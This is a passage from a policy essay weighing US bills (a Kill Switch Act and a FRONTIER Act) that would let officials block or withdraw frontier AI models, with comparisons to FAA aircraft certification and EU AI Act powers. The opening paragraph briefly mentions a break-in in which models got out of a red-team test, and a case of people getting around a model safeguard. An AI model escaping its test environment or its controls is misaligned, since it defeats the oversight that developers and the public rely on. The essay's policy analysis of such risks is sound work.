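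The bill, which has not become law, might cover the Hugging Face break-in even though that began in a structured test. The bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, so a government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models got out. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) also cites Commerce's "awkward" use of export law, but the Fable case probably doesn't meet the bill's trigger. It involved people getting around a safeguard, not a model escaping control or causing the required damage. The bill also applies only to companies that offer a model through an API or similar service, so it would probably not cover a developer that only publishes weights.

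A reporting system needs someone who can investigate the reports. According to the Canary Institute's essay, the Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security demand documents and testimony, but the FRONTIER Act contains no such power. The essay compares this with aviation, where investigators can compel evidence after a crash. It also cites the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that had no statutory basis or subpoena power. The government dissolved the board in January 2025, while the board was investigating a major telecommunications break-in.

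The European Commission already has powers of this kind, although it does not approve models in advance. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by demanding documents, testing models and fining providers. It can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market.

### Why approval works for aircraft

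Supporters of advance approval often point to other dangerous technologies. Mark and Scher, for example, cite aircraft certification. The Federal Aviation Administration first approves the design of an aircraft and then approves its manufacturer to build copies. Airlines can't put a new type into ordinary service until this process is complete.

Aircraft certification works partly because engineers know what they have to prove. Published rules cover structural strength, engine failure and other matters. For failures that would destroy an airliner, the usual target is less than one per billion flight hours. Test flights alone could not demonstrate this, so engineers combine tests with known failure rates for parts and calculations of how failures could occur together. AI developers have no comparable method, because a model's individual weights don't have failure rates to add up.

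The aircraft that regulators approve also has to match the one that passengers board. During approval of the 737 MAX, Boeing gave an automatic control system more power to push the plane's nose down. This came after an early safety assessment, and key FAA staff did not fully understand the change. Two crashes later killed 346 people. AI developers change models and safeguards far more often than manufacturers change aircraft designs, so officials would need to know which changes require new tests.

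The FAA says approving a new aircraft type can take five to nine years, which is tolerable because airlines may fly the design for decades. A leading AI model may be out of date in a few months, so approval for AI would have to rely on much shorter tests and accept more uncertainty.

AI meets one condition better than aviation does, because the provider of a hosted model can withdraw it from all users within minutes. This makes a mistaken approval less harmful than it would be for an aircraft. The advantage doesn't extend to models with published weights, since the provider can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded.

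### The case for and against a power to block

Bullock makes a good argument for a statutory power from what happened without one. Commerce stopped the use of Fable under laws not written for AI, and Anthropic had no established procedure for defending itself. A government facing a real emergency will probably act again, whether or not Congress has passed a better law. A statute could at least require evidence, public reasons and a way to appeal.

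Leaving the decision to developers also creates a conflict of interest, because a company that launches a dangerous model earns the revenue while a hospital or bank may suffer most of the damage. Competition gives even a cautious company a reason to hurry. Fines imposed after a release can partly correct these incentives, but they can't retrieve the model's weights or undo a large attack.

The case against letting officials block a release starts with the limits of testing. Officials may block a model that would have helped defenders far more than attackers, and they will find it hard to prove afterwards whether the decision was right. Blocking the model would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing one with similar abilities a few months later. If American hospitals and software makers had lost access in the meantime, they could be less prepared for attacks.

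The more serious objection is political, because after *Slaughter* a president can dismiss the officials who decide which companies may sell their best models. The Center for American Progress points to the administration's earlier dispute with Anthropic, which the Defense Department designated a "supply chain risk" in February. An official could use a real safety concern as cover for punishing a critic or helping a competitor. Even with a short delay, the company's model might lose most of its time as the best on the market.

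The Center would still give the president a temporary power, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps an override by Congress. Disclosure and quick court review are more useful protections than the override, because since *INS v. Chadha* (1983) Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

A narrow power seems better than leaving officials to improvise, if a court can hear the developer within days and the government has to prove its case. The evidence for requiring approval of every new frontier model is much weaker. For hosted models, notice, testing and an emergency power to withdraw them would probably deal with most of the danger with less burden. An enforceable wait makes more sense before the weights of a powerful model are published, because an order to withdraw them would come too late.
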